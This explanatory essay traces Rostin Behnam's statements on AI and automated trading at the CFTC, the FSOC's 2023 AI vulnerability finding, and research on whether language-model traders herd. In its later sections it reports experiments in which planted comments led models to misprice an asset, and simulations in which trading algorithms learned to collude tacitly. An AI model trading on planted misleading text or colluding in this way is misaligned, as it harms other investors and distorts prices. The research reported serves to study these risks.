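# Rostin Behnam on artificial intelligence, trading and financial stability

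## Behnam's two posts and the years before AI became a theme

Rostin Behnam is an American lawyer who led the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets, from January 2021 to January 2025. As head of the CFTC, he also had a vote on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the body of US financial regulators that watches for risks to the whole financial system. In November 2023, he spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) at the CFTC in a speech on the Treasury market. A month later, the Council listed AI as a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that could turn a shock into wider financial damage. CFTC staff published an advisory on AI in December 2024. Until the middle of 2023, Behnam's main speeches mentioned AI only in passing, if at all, but he had held firm views on automated trading and how to write rules for it since his first months in office.

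Behnam spent six and a half years as counsel to the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, and took the oath as a commissioner on 6 September 2017, according to Rosen (2017), in *CFTC Commissioner Behnam reflects and inflects in Georgetown*. He became acting chairman on 21 January 2021, according to the Commodity Markets Council's *Rostin “Russ” Behnam, CFTC Chairman*, or on 22 January, according to Powell (2021), in *Behnam confirmed as CFTC Chair; White House nominates two for CFTC Commissioner*. The Senate confirmed him that December, and he took the oath as the agency's 15th chairman on 4 January 2022. Basar (2025), in *Behman to Continue to Advocate for CFTC to Regulate Cash Crypto*, dates the chairmanship from September 2021, but that was when the Senate received his nomination. In a farewell speech on 8 January 2025, *Keynote Address of Chairman Rostin Behnam* (2025),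 he said he would step down as chairman at noon on 20 January and leave the agency on 7 February.

### Derivatives and the firms that handle them

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as corn, crude oil or an interest rate. A farmer who plants corn in April may worry that the price will fall before the harvest. The farmer can sell a futures contract, which is a promise to deliver 5,000 bushels in December at, say, $4.50 each. If corn is worth only $4.00 by then, the crop brings in $2,500 less than it would have at $4.50, but the contract gains about $2,500. If corn rises to $5.00, the loss on the contract offsets the extra income from the crop. Either way, the farmer ends up with about $4.50 a bushel. Traders call this hedging. The buyer of the contract may be a cereal maker worried that the price will rise, or a speculator who expects it to.

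Options (the right to buy or sell at a set price) and swaps (agreements to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one) serve similar purposes. The trading also produces a public price for future corn or oil, which people who never trade can use to plan. At his confirmation hearing in October 2021, Behnam said that farmers, manufacturers, energy producers and pension funds rely on these markets (Senate Agriculture Committee, *Nomination of the Honorable Rostin Behnam, of Maryland, to be Chairman*, 2023).

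An exchange matches buyers with sellers, and writes and enforces rules for its traders. Once it has matched a trade, a clearinghouse becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer, so neither depends on the other's ability to pay. The clearinghouse protects itself by collecting margin, a deposit that depends on the size and risk of the position. Most customers reach it through a futures commission merchant, a broker that takes their orders, holds their money and must pay what they owe if they cannot. These brokers held more than $456 billion of customers' money in March 2022, as Powell (2022) reported in *Chair Behnam again calls for expanded CFTC authority in cash crypto markets*.

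If a broker fails too, the clearinghouse can draw on a default fund that its member firms pay into. FIA, the brokers' trade association, says members contribute 96% of the money in those funds, or $67 billion, in a speech that appears in Markets Media's *Expo 2022 The Role of Innovation and Intermediation*. FIA was arguing against plans to do without its members, so it had reason to stress the number.

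### What the CFTC and the Council can do

Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to oversee futures and extended its oversight to most of the swaps market after the 2008 financial crisis. Five commissioners vote on its rules. The agency registers and examines exchanges, clearinghouses and brokers, and brings civil cases for fraud and manipulation. It had about 700 employees at the end of Behnam's term and depends on Congress for its annual budget.

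Its powers thin out quickly beyond derivatives. In the cash market, where people buy the commodity itself, it has no general power to set rules in advance. For crypto tokens that count as commodities, it can act only once a fraud has happened, as Behnam told a House committee in *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam Before The Future of Digital Assets* (2023). (Tokens that count as securities belong to a different agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.)

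The CFTC also has no direct authority over third-party providers, outside companies that supply software, data, computing or AI models to financial firms. Early in 2023, a cyber incident at one of them, ION Cleared Derivatives, left some brokers unable to report their positions accurately and on time. The CFTC had to pause a regular public report on traders' holdings as a result. In his March 2023 keynote, *CFTC Chairman* (2023), Behnam said that current law could not have prevented the incident and asked Congress to consider what role the agency should have over such companies.

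The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the crisis, created the Council in 2010. Before then, each regulator oversaw its own part of finance and nobody was responsible for watching the whole. The Council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight other federal agencies, and an independent member with insurance expertise. State regulators and a few others attend without a vote. The CFTC chair has a seat because derivatives tie banks, funds and companies to one another, and much of the resulting risk passes through a few clearinghouses.

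The Council sends Congress an annual report on the vulnerabilities it sees. It cannot write trading rules, but it can place a large nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision and designate a clearinghouse as systemically important, which brings stricter oversight. Otherwise it mostly makes recommendations, which an agency can decline if it explains why. Behnam had one of ten votes on what the Council published, so its text is not a record of his own words. He and the Council agreed on crypto. In October 2022 the Council unanimously issued a report calling on Congress to close the regulatory gap in the crypto cash market, and Behnam kept citing the report until he left.

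### Automated trading and the "false sense of supervision"

On 6 May 2010 the prices of many US shares and stock index futures rapidly plunged and recovered, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Two years later a coding error cost Knight Capital, a securities trading firm, more than $460 million. The CFTC responded by proposing Regulation AT (for "automated trading") in 2015, and revised the proposal in 2016. The first version would have required checks at three levels before orders reached the market: certain trading firms, their brokers and the exchange. The second version cut this to two. The CFTC had adopted neither version when Behnam joined it.

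Behnam wanted the work finished. In *Remarks of Commissioner Rostin Behnam before the FIA/SIFMA Asset Management Group* (February 2018), a speech to asset managers, he said the failure of an automated trading system was "not a question of if, but simply when". He borrowed an idea from the consultant Chris Clearfield, who had compared markets to Sweden's road safety programme. The idea is to assume that people and machines will make mistakes, and to build the system so that one mistake does not spread. Behnam was still using this language in his farewell speech seven years later.

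The phrase about supervision comes from a speech that May to energy companies in Houston, *Remarks of Commissioner Rostin Behnam before Energy Risk USA, Houston, Texas* (2018). Behnam described a market that was replacing personal dealings with "algorithms and machine learning", which digest the data and tell people when to step in. He said firms were free to use such tools but could not hand over their legal duties to them. He then recalled an exchange official on a conference panel talking about traders who were new to electronic markets and unsure of the rules. The automated setting might give such traders a false sense of supervision, so that they assumed something was constantly watching for risky behavior and felt their own duties were lighter. The text does not make it quite clear how much of this was the official's point and how much was Behnam's, though in 2025 he recalled it as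 his own warning.

The same speech contained a good example of the problem. The CFTC had just settled a case against Deutsche Bank over spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The bank's surveillance software had flagged specific instances of possible misconduct, but the bank had not followed up on most of them.

Behnam also pointed out that spoofing requires intent, which "at this point in the case law" still required a human. Prosecutors could show intent in the case of Michael Coscia, the first trader convicted of spoofing, because his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act like a decoy. The CFTC had also sued a programmer and his company for allegedly building a spoofing tool for someone else, so it could also pursue a supplier that knowingly helped a customer break the law. Behnam did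 not address the harder case of a system that arrived at the same trading pattern without anyone asking for it.

Behnam mentioned AI by name in a speech in Singapore on 1 November 2018, *Remarks of CFTC Commissioner Rostin Behnam at the ASIFMA 2018 Annual Conference*, listing it among new financial technologies, between machine learning and distributed ledgers. He then made a proposal that would fit AI well. Drawing on the troubles of self-driving cars, he suggested that regulators and industry build a closed test environment in which suppliers would have to show that their models could withstand extreme conditions before anyone used them in a live market. He said the idea needed more thought. Developers had told him how hard it was to find training data for every situation that might arise. He also repeated an engineer's remark that humans are generally terrible at overseeing highly automated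 systems, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of holding humans responsible for them.

### Principles-based regulation and the 2020 vote

The CFTC has a long tradition of principles-based regulation, meaning rules that state the result a firm must achieve and leave the method largely to the firm. For example, a principles-based rule might require an exchange to prevent disruptive orders, whereas a prescriptive rule might require it to reject orders above a certain size. Principles-based rules remain suitable for longer as technology changes, but a firm may not know that it has failed to comply until the regulator says so.

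Behnam supported principles-based regulation on three conditions, which he first set out in the February 2018 speech: regulators must give clear guidance, have adequate means of measuring whether firms comply, and be willing to enforce the rules and punish firms that fall short. He repeated these conditions almost word for word for the rest of his time at the agency, including in *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the FIA Boca 2024*, where he said there was "nothing light touch" about principles-based regulation and promised not to put forward any proposal or policy that failed to meet them.

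Behnam cast the only vote against the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which the CFTC's commissioners adopted by four votes to one on 8 December 2020, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) recorded. Quintenz (2020), a commissioner who backed the rule, lists its three parts in *Statement of Support by Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz Regarding Final Rule*. Exchanges must have rules reasonably designed to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, put all electronic orders through risk controls before the orders trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

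He had already dissented from the proposal in June. In that first *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020), he noted that the Commission believed exchanges were already dealing with "most, if not all" of the risks, and asked what the rule added beyond a box to tick. He also objected that it left its key terms undefined. An exchange could not tell what counted as a "market disruption", and the Commission could decide later, perhaps in an enforcement case after something had gone wrong, which he called a blank check. Both complaints follow from the rule's vagueness, since it required nothing of exchanges at the time but could later be read to require anything. He wrote that good principles-based regulation should look a lot like rules-based regulation.

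By December he had a stronger example. On 20 April 2020, with the pandemic sharply reducing demand for oil, the main US crude oil future fell by more than $39 in twenty minutes and settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. The drop triggered automatic brakes on trading of the kind Regulation AT had envisaged. In his second dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020), Behnam complained that the Commission had withdrawn Regulation AT before its staff could study how well such controls had worked. He concluded that "nothing is better than something". The episode is weak evidence that trading software caused the crash, and Behnam conceded that nobody had yet accounted for all the causes. But it seems a strong argument for studying the crash before settling the rule.

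The majority objected mainly to how detailed Regulation AT was. Heath Tarbert, then the chairman, said it would have frozen a set of controls in time, according to S&P Global. In its withdrawal notice, the CFTC (2020) also rejected making more kinds of firms register, or making them hand over their source code without a subpoena. Behnam had said in Singapore that markets had outgrown the old text, and in 2020 he asked colleagues to revise it and keep what was sound.

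In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Proposed Rules for Electronic Trading* (2020), Dan Berkovitz called the new principles a limited step worth putting out for comment, but opposed the withdrawal. He later voted for the final rule. The advocacy group Better Markets agreed with Behnam on substance. Markets Media's *FIA Praises CFTC for Electronic Trading and Bankruptcy Rules* includes the group's statement that the rule would do "almost nothing new".

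### Crypto takes over, 2021 to mid-2023

Automated trading became a lower priority for Behnam once he ran the agency. In *Biden's pick to lead commodities regulator flags climate as priority*, Prentice and Schroeder (2021) concluded from his confirmation hearing that his top priorities were climate risk and digital currencies. His opening statement covered both, along with clearinghouses, customer protection and cybersecurity. It referred to "rapidly advancing technology" but not to AI, and AI did not come up in his exchanges with Senators Stabenow, Boozman, Brown and Tuberville.

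Behnam mentioned AI once in his keynote at the industry's annual conference in Boca Raton, Florida, in March 2022. According to Powell's account, he had told the CFTC's Division of Data to rebuild the agency's analytical tools using cloud computing and advances in AI and machine learning. In that account, he said nothing in the keynote about traders' use of AI.

The larger subject that day was disintermediation, which means removing the broker between the customer and the clearinghouse. Decentralized finance, in which software on a shared ledger does the work of banks and brokers, was its extreme form. Behnam also had a more immediate case to consider, a proposal by the crypto exchange FTX to let ordinary customers trade with borrowed money and clear their trades directly. As FIA described the plan, the system would run around the clock, recalculate margin every 30 seconds and automatically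 sell off a customer's position if the deposit fell short. The plan would automate a job that brokers do with their own capital and some judgment, and Behnam promised to be "careful, patient, and deliberative" about it. FTX collapsed that November. Behnam later told the House that one of the few FTX companies to stay out of the bankruptcy had done so because CFTC rules required it to keep customers' money separate.

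By the Boca Raton conference in March 2023, his concern had widened to firms that combine several market roles, for instance by running an exchange, a clearinghouse and a brokerage. The CFTC had written its rules for each kind of firm separately, and Behnam asked who would handle the conflicts of interest when one company filled several roles. He had more than 30 items on the agency's agenda, including rules on cybersecurity and outside vendors. ChatGPT had been released more than three months earlier, but the prepared text of his conference speech does not mention AI.

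Behnam's written testimony to the House on 6 June 2023 doesn't mention AI either; it is entirely about crypto. Later that month the CFTC's enforcement division set up a task force on cybersecurity and emerging technologies, and this time it listed AI among them.

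## What Behnam told Congress and conferences about AI

Behnam spoke about AI at length on 16 November 2023, at an annual conference on the market for US government debt. Less than three weeks earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, which directed the government to develop standards and tests for AI systems. In *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the 2023 U.S. Treasury Market Conference* (2023), Behnam said the CFTC was well placed to respond because it had already built and used AI tools. Then and over the next fourteen months, much of what he said about AI in prepared speeches concerned the agency's own work. He said more about the dangers when members of Congress asked him.

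### The Treasury market speech

The tools depended on years of work on data. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required firms to report every swap, but the CFTC at first largely let them decide how, and they did not settle on common formats. Behnam, who usually defended principles-based regulation, said the agency had needed to switch to more detailed rules. Common codes for firms and products would then let it link records from different markets.

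In the summer of 2023, staff and contractors in the CFTC's Division of Data deployed a model that looks for errors in the trading data that exchanges send to the agency. Analysts must clean this data before using it, since a misplaced decimal point can look like an enormous trade. Behnam said the model found anomalies that the agency had missed and saved its analysts time. He called the results unprecedented but gave no figures for errors found or false alarms, so it is hard to tell how large the gain was.

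The enforcement division already used algorithms and very large data sets to search for spoofing, and had brought cases as a result, but it did not yet use AI for this. The algorithms could also detect cross-market spoofing, in which a trader places deceptive orders in one market to profit in a related one. Behnam expected AI to make these searches faster and more accurate. Software to read the thousands of pages of PDFs and emails the agency receives each year was further off because it would cost more to start.

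His three priorities for AI were broad enough to fit almost any policy, including taking no action for some time. The first was to promote responsible AI and innovation. The second was to understand how AI applies to markets, their participants and the larger financial system, and how it affects everyone involved, especially the public. The third was to identify trends and their effects on markets and the economy.

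Behnam said CFTC staff would soon announce a task force on AI in derivatives markets, separate from the one the enforcement division had set up in June. In the new year, the task force would publish a request for comment, a list of questions an agency uses to gather information before deciding whether to act. The questions would cover how firms used AI in areas such as trading, risk management and cybersecurity, with a focus on concerns such as safety and security, bias and customer protection. Behnam said the answers would help the CFTC decide whether it needed new guidance or rules.

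### The request for comment

The task force published its request on 25 January 2024. Behnam discussed it the next day in a speech to derivatives lawyers, *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the ABA Business Law Section* (2024). The staff wrote the questions, and asking about a risk does not establish that it exists. But Behnam endorsed the request's general purpose, saying it would help the agency understand AI's uses and risks, both in its own markets and in the larger financial system. He also expected it to help the CFTC choose its own AI projects.

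The speech took its theme from *Gran Turismo*, a film about a video game player who becomes a racing driver. Behnam said AI offers significant benefits, much like a place at the racing academy in the film, but that the driver of a real car "can't hit the reset button" after a crash. The only other risk he raised was AI-driven fraud, which the CFTC's customer education office had just warned the public about.

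### The House hearing of 6 March 2024

Less than six weeks later, Behnam appeared before the House Agriculture Committee. His written statement, *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam* (2024), contains five sentences on AI. He called AI a source of "challenges and opportunities", said he was proud of the request for comment, and listed ways AI might help the agency monitor markets, find pockets of stress and enforce its rules. Only the last sentence, on the fraud warning, mentioned a danger, and he left it out when he spoke. He also described the request as part of a vision he had held since his first days as chairman. That is consistent with his instruction to the data division, by March 2022, to rebuild its tools with the help of AI, but less so with how little he had said about traders' use of AI in his main speeches as chairman.

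In the House Committee on Agriculture's *Hearing for the Purpose of Receiving Testimony from the Honorable Rostin Behnam* (2024), David Scott of Georgia, the committee's senior Democrat, noted that Behnam had said some good things about AI and asked whether he also saw dangers. "100 percent," Behnam replied. He said a regulator had to be very focused on AI's risks, and that AI could harm the financial system, and ultimately the economy, if people did not use it appropriately. He said the CFTC was still gathering facts, but that policy, an advisory or guidance could follow.

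Scott's question invited agreement, so Behnam's "100 percent" alone is weak evidence of his views. His remark about the financial system is stronger evidence, because Scott had not raised the subject. That remark is the closest Behnam came at the hearing to calling AI a system-wide risk, though he did not explain how the harm would occur.

Andrea Salinas of Oregon asked what AI-driven fraud the CFTC was seeing and how large the threat was. Behnam said it was a bit early, and talked mostly about how the firms his agency oversaw were using AI. He had gathered from "anecdotal conversations" that some of the richer and more sophisticated firms already used it, and he thought many of the others, perhaps all, would follow. Many firms kept quiet about their systems because they regarded them as intellectual property. He had some sympathy with that, but said the regulator needed to "see the whole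 playing field" and make sure that firms knew what their AI was and how it would react under different scenarios.

So Behnam had no systematic account of how firms in the agency's markets used AI. This helps explain why he wanted to ask questions before writing rules, which he worried might not match how firms used the technology. But a request for comment seems a weak way to learn about systems that firms keep secret, since they have little reason to describe them in a public letter. The CFTC examines exchanges and brokers, so it could also have asked them privately. Behnam did not say whether it had.

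John Rose of Tennessee asked about quantum computers, which might one day break current encryption or solve problems that would help someone manipulate a market. Behnam said quantum computing and AI were related in many ways, and his answer was mostly about AI. The CFTC's core principles, the broad duties in its governing law, already addressed some of the issues, such as governance and keeping markets free from fraud and manipulation. But he thought the technology was so new that the agency, and "potentially this Committee legislatively", had to take a fresh look at what to do. He did not say what a new law might contain. Asked about resources, he thought the CFTC had enough to keep up, as long as its budget was predictable.

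David Rouzer of North Carolina suggested copying Britain's Digital Sandbox, where firms test products on protected data, away from the live market. Behnam replied that he had not decided in advance what role AI should have, but that the CFTC had to get ahead of it. He then said the law limited the agency's power to offer a sandbox, which he took to mean a place where firms would be protected from certain regulatory actions. Rouzer had proposed something different, since testing a model on old data need not excuse a firm from any rule. Behnam himself had suggested a closed test environment in Singapore in 2018.

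Rouzer asked for a list of the legal obstacles. In a written reply, Behnam discussed digital assets and did not mention AI. He said the agency had what it needed "at this time" to deal with changing markets, and he did not ask for new authority to exempt digital asset firms. That is hard to reconcile with his statement to Rose that Congress might need to act on AI, unless he meant the reply to apply only to crypto.

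When Dusty Johnson of South Dakota asked how markets might change over the next three to five years, Behnam described a progression from trading floors to electronic trading, high-frequency trading and then AI. He spent most of his answer, though, on companies that combine the roles of broker, exchange and clearinghouse. Donald Davis of North Carolina asked what tools the CFTC used against price manipulation, and Behnam described its surveillance experts and its data. He did not mention AI, though he had recommended it for much the same job four months earlier.

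Jahana Hayes of Connecticut pointed out that the office that issues warnings about AI scams gets its money from the same fund that pays whistleblowers. A few large awards could drain the fund and force the office to furlough its staff. Behnam agreed that Congress should fix this.

### From Boca Raton to the farewell speech

Six days after the hearing, Behnam told the futures industry in Boca Raton that it was "too early to tell" where 2024 would lead on AI, and he asked his audience to send comments by 24 April. In June, after the comment period had closed, he mentioned AI only once in *Keynote Address of CFTC Chairman Rostin Behnam at the Piper Sandler Global* (2024), a speech to a conference on exchanges and trading. He listed the request for comment among the agency's recent work but did not say what the comments contained.

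In his farewell speech of 8 January 2025, Behnam said that the AI vision he had described in 2023 was "well on its way to realization". He mostly cited staffing and plans. He had named the CFTC's first chief AI officer in May 2024, and the Division of Data had launched an annual plan for data and AI. In the year before the speech, 300 of about 700 employees had taken training in data science, programming or cloud-based tools. Such courses need not involve AI, and the number of employees trained is weak evidence that the CFTC could assess a trading firm's model.

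He also reported that the task force had consulted market participants, AI suppliers and other regulators, and that a staff advisory had followed in December. He mentioned AI's risks but named none of them. The version he read aloud at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, left out the chief AI officer and the annual plan, according to the transcript, Brookings' *Commodity Derivatives Regulation* (2025), although his host had mentioned the new AI post when introducing him.

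### Which risks he attached to AI

Behnam was clearest about opacity, the difficulty of knowing how an AI system works or will react. His answer to Salinas covered both the regulator, which cannot see into firms' systems, and the firms, which may not fully understand their own. He plainly meant this as a risk of AI, though he did not use the word "opacity" there, and when he used it in his answers after the hearing, he meant the clearing system. He proposed no way to check whether a firm understood its AI well enough, whereas his 2018 idea of a test environment had been more concrete.

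He also treated fraud as a risk of AI, but he gave no cases or figures, even when Salinas asked about the scale. He discussed manipulation mainly as something AI would help the CFTC catch. He did not return to the problem he had left open in 2018, of a system that starts spoofing without anyone asking it to.

Behnam came closest to that problem when Kat Cammack of Florida asked him about decentralized finance. According to the House Committee on Agriculture's record, he described people who write a trading program that then runs without human intervention. He said the CFTC's rules still applied to such a program if it offered derivatives to customers, and that the agency had brought such cases. But he told the committee's chairman that finding someone to hold responsible could be difficult. The same difficulty could arise with AI, although he was not discussing it.

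Behnam often spoke about cyberattacks, but he did not present them as a risk of AI or describe attackers using it. In the Treasury market speech, he discussed a recent attack on the US broker of a large Chinese bank, then called AI an important part of "these efforts", which seems to mean the agency's defenses. He expected the request for comment to ask how firms used AI in cybersecurity. In his answer to Rose, he said quantum computing would disrupt the protection of data.

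Behnam's main example of dependence on an outside provider was the cyberattack on ION in early 2023. Brokers used ION's software to manage orders and to execute and process trades. He told the lawyers that the damage to each broker depended on which of ION's applications it used and how well it could work around them. CFTC staff were already drafting proposals on cybersecurity, and he asked them to look for weaknesses in firms' dealings with suppliers as well. This work led to the operational resilience proposal of December 2023.

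Something similar could happen if many brokers rented an AI model from one company and that company failed. Behnam did not make this comparison. In both his speech to the lawyers and his House testimony, he discussed ION under cyber risk and then AI as a separate topic.

The CFTC itself had also come to depend on a provider. It had moved its databases to Amazon's cloud, which Behnam called a "gamechanger" because it gave a small agency access to advanced algorithms and AI. After the hearing, he told Rose in writing that the CFTC took in more than 15 billion records a day. The cloud let it properly analyze some of the largest data sets for the first time, including the orders traders send to exchanges. Rose pointed out that the CFTC now faced the same vendor risk as the firms it regulated, but asked only how it would prevent data leaks and misuse. Behnam answered that question but did not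 discuss what would happen if the provider failed.

Behnam warned the House Committee on Agriculture about concentration among futures commission merchants, a type of broker. He said their number had fallen from 177 to about 64 in twenty years, while the customer money they held had grown from about $80 billion to about half a trillion dollars. The five largest held 62% of it. If one or more of them failed, he said, the consequences for the financial system would be "dire". He was also talking about proposed bank capital rules that might drive more brokers out of the business. One could make a similar argument about a market with only a few AI suppliers, but Behnam did not apply this warning to AI.

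Behnam did not raise herding in the prepared texts of these five speeches, in his testimony or in his answers to the committee. Herding means many traders making the same trade at the same time, here because they rely on the same or similar models or data. But he was aware of crowded trades, and a long passage of the Treasury market speech dealt with the basis trade, in which hedge funds typically buy government bonds and sell futures on them to profit from a small gap in price.

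Between March and September 2023, the net short position of these funds and similar traders in two-year Treasury futures rose from just under 500,000 contracts to nearly 1.4 million. Behnam said the increase came mostly from existing traders taking larger positions and less from new traders. He added that several agencies oversaw the trade, but none could see all of it. He did not discuss whether the traders were using similar models.

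## The Council's warning about herding and shared models

On 14 December 2023, four weeks after Behnam's Treasury market speech, the Council named the use of AI in financial services as a vulnerability for the first time. The Council's *Annual Report 2023* lists it as one of 14 vulnerabilities and covers it in less than three pages. Most of the dangers that section describes are to a single firm or its customers. It does not discuss herding, although Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), raised that danger at the meeting where the Council approved the report.

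### The 2023 report and Behnam's vote

The Council granted that AI could cut costs, find complex relationships in data and improve accuracy. Financial firms already used it to detect fraud, serve customers, review documents and decide on consumer loans.

Much of the Council's discussion of risk concerned opacity. Some AI systems are "black boxes", so a lender may not be able to tell whether a model is sound, and biased or wrong results can go unnoticed. The Council also listed cyber risk, poor control of data, and models that fit their training data too closely to cope with new conditions. Generative AI, which produces text and other content, can give false answers so convincing that only an expert would catch them.

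The Council discussed shared suppliers mainly in the next section, on third-party providers. It cited a survey in which 98% of financial organizations used some form of cloud computing, and noted that the Treasury had already raised concerns about how few companies sell it. It recommended that Congress give the housing finance and credit union regulators, and "other relevant agencies", adequate powers over such providers. It did not name the CFTC in that recommendation, though Behnam had asked Congress that March to consider what role his agency should have.

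The Council's advice on AI was milder. It recommended that firms and regulators monitor the technology and build their expertise, and noted that existing rules might already apply.

Behnam and every other voting member voted for the report. According to the Council's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), he picked out nonbank finance, the Treasury market, climate risk and digital assets as especially relevant to derivatives. He also noted that the report identified AI as an emerging vulnerability for the first time, and said the CFTC would keep working with the Council on AI and cyber risk. The minutes, which summarize his remarks, do not record him naming any particular danger from AI.

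Behnam's vote for the report is very weak evidence of what he thought about AI. The agencies' staffs wrote the report together, and a single resolution covered all 14 vulnerabilities. Gensler voted for it too, although he thought the larger danger went beyond its discussion of AI. Behnam's name also appears under a statement that the report's recommendations should be "fully addressed", but the Dodd-Frank Act requires a statement from members. Their successors signed the same paragraph two years later, in a report that was much more favorable to AI.

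### One model, many firms

Gensler argued that large AI models need so much data and computing power that a few companies may come to supply most of them, while everyone else builds products on top. In his prepared text, the SEC's *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), he said this could promote herding, because firms that relied on the same base model or data supplier would get the same signal. According to the minutes, he added that some firms, such as regional banks, might not know they were exposed. He said regulators would need to update their guidance on checking models, but that this "will not be sufficient", because such checks mostly deal with one firm at a time.

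Suppose 100 firms each have a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about 10 sell on average, give or take 3, and more than 20 sell on fewer than one day in a thousand. If they all follow one model that has a 10% chance of producing a sell signal, all 100 sell on about one day in ten and none sell on the other days.

The average is still 10 a day, and an examiner looking at any single firm would see the same 10% chance in both cases. But on the day when everyone sells, the price must fall until someone outside the group is willing to buy. The fall may also force other traders to sell if they cannot meet demands for more margin.

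Real firms would probably fall somewhere in between. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a formula that covers such cases. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one firm's behavior, $N$ the number of firms, and $\rho$ the average correlation between two firms, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they move in step. The variance of the group's average is then

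$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as more firms join, but the second does not. In the example, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the typical swing from 3 firms to about 10. With 1,000 firms, the typical swing would be about 1% of the group if the firms were independent, but still nearly 10% if the correlation were 0.1.

The example is exaggerated in one respect, because firms that share a model may hold different positions, ask it different questions or overrule it. Selling together is also not always harmful, since if the bad news is true, the selling moves the price to the right level sooner. The danger therefore depends on how alike AI traders are and on what happens when they are all wrong.

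Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, was also worried about dependence on a few large technology companies, including for the AI models that he expected to drive much of the decision-making in finance. He complained that the Council was not using its powers. According to the minutes, he pointed out that it had no nonbank financial company under designation at the time, and said it should make clear that its power to designate them was not defunct. But that power covers companies that mainly do financial business, so it might not reach a general AI developer.

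### Do AI traders herd?

Economists often use "herding" in a narrower sense than Gensler does, to mean ignoring one's own information to copy other traders. The Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested for this by repeating a 2009 experiment with four language models in place of the original 32 financial professionals. Each trader sees the price, the earlier trades and a private clue about an asset that may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. The clue is right 70% of the time. The trader says whether they would buy, sell or do nothing for each possible clue, which shows whether the clue affects their decision.

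In the first version of the experiment, the models followed their clues in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second, where the asset's value might not have changed, the models followed their clues in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The professionals made the same trade regardless of their clue in 19% of decisions in the first version and 12% in the second. The models did so in 9% of decisions in the first version, when they traded against the crowd, and in none in the second.

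Some of this independence was a mistake. In one round, the earlier traders had mostly bought, and the price had reached 62. One model's answer was that, with a bad clue, it would value the asset at 30 and sell. That valuation left out the information in the earlier purchases. With that information included, the asset was worth about 83 on average even with a bad clue, so the model should have bought.

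Hansen and Lee (2026) found that models given extra guidance on making optimal decisions followed the crowd 47% of the time. The professionals did so about 6% of the time, though following the crowd was profitable more often in the models' run. Hansen and Lee expect financial firms to tune their models in a similar way, so the 47% figure may be a better guide to real trading than the more reassuring results.

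Neither result tests Gensler's fear about traders who all get the same clue, because the experiment gave each trader private clues. Hansen and Lee say they were not studying shared models. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of their work, Liu adds that almost all the information available to AI is public, so it is unclear what would count as a private clue in a real market.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) bears more directly on whether models trade alike. In its experiments, language models mostly traded near an asset's true value and produced milder bubbles than people do. But they also ended up with more similar portfolios, which suggests that their strategies varied less. Such a market could be calmer on most days but still have more traders making the same mistake.

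### What happens when they share a mistake

Ross and colleagues tested both halves of this warning. They first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remaining parts were more alike among the more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so requiring firms to use different suppliers might not help much. They estimate that mixing models could remove only about half of the variance in a single model's behavior. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the 21 pairs they compared came from just seven models.

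They then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value, so acting alike helped here.

The result reversed when every model received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the error with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded toward the true value only 42% of the time, down from 100% with neutral comments.

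This seems to be the best evidence for Gensler's mechanism, although it points to shared information more than to a shared model. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studies the same channel in AI agents that look up overlapping information. But the test by Ross and colleagues was harsh. The comments told the models to trade on the lower value, so the errors partly measure how readily the models follow instructions. The test also compared the models with random traders, who read nothing. Human traders who all saw the same false story might have done badly too.

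Researchers use artificial markets because herding is hard to identify in real ones. If fifty funds sell on the same morning, an outsider can't easily tell whether they copied one another, rented the same model or read the same news. Laboratory experiments can separate these causes, but they can't show how many real firms act on the same model or how much money those firms control. Those numbers matter most in the example of the 100 firms, and Behnam did not have them either.

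The artificial markets are also small. *Machine Spirits* (2026), for example, uses six traders and fifty periods. Some of its markets mix different models, which is a step toward real markets, where AI systems from different companies will trade alongside people and may amplify or counteract what those people do. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI traders follow the crowd more when markets are under stress.

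### Algorithms that learn to collude

AI traders might also coordinate without sharing a model or a source of news. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with a few well-informed traders, each a separate algorithm that learned by trial and error. The algorithms could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively on their information. This gave them higher profits than competition would have and made prices less informative for everyone else.

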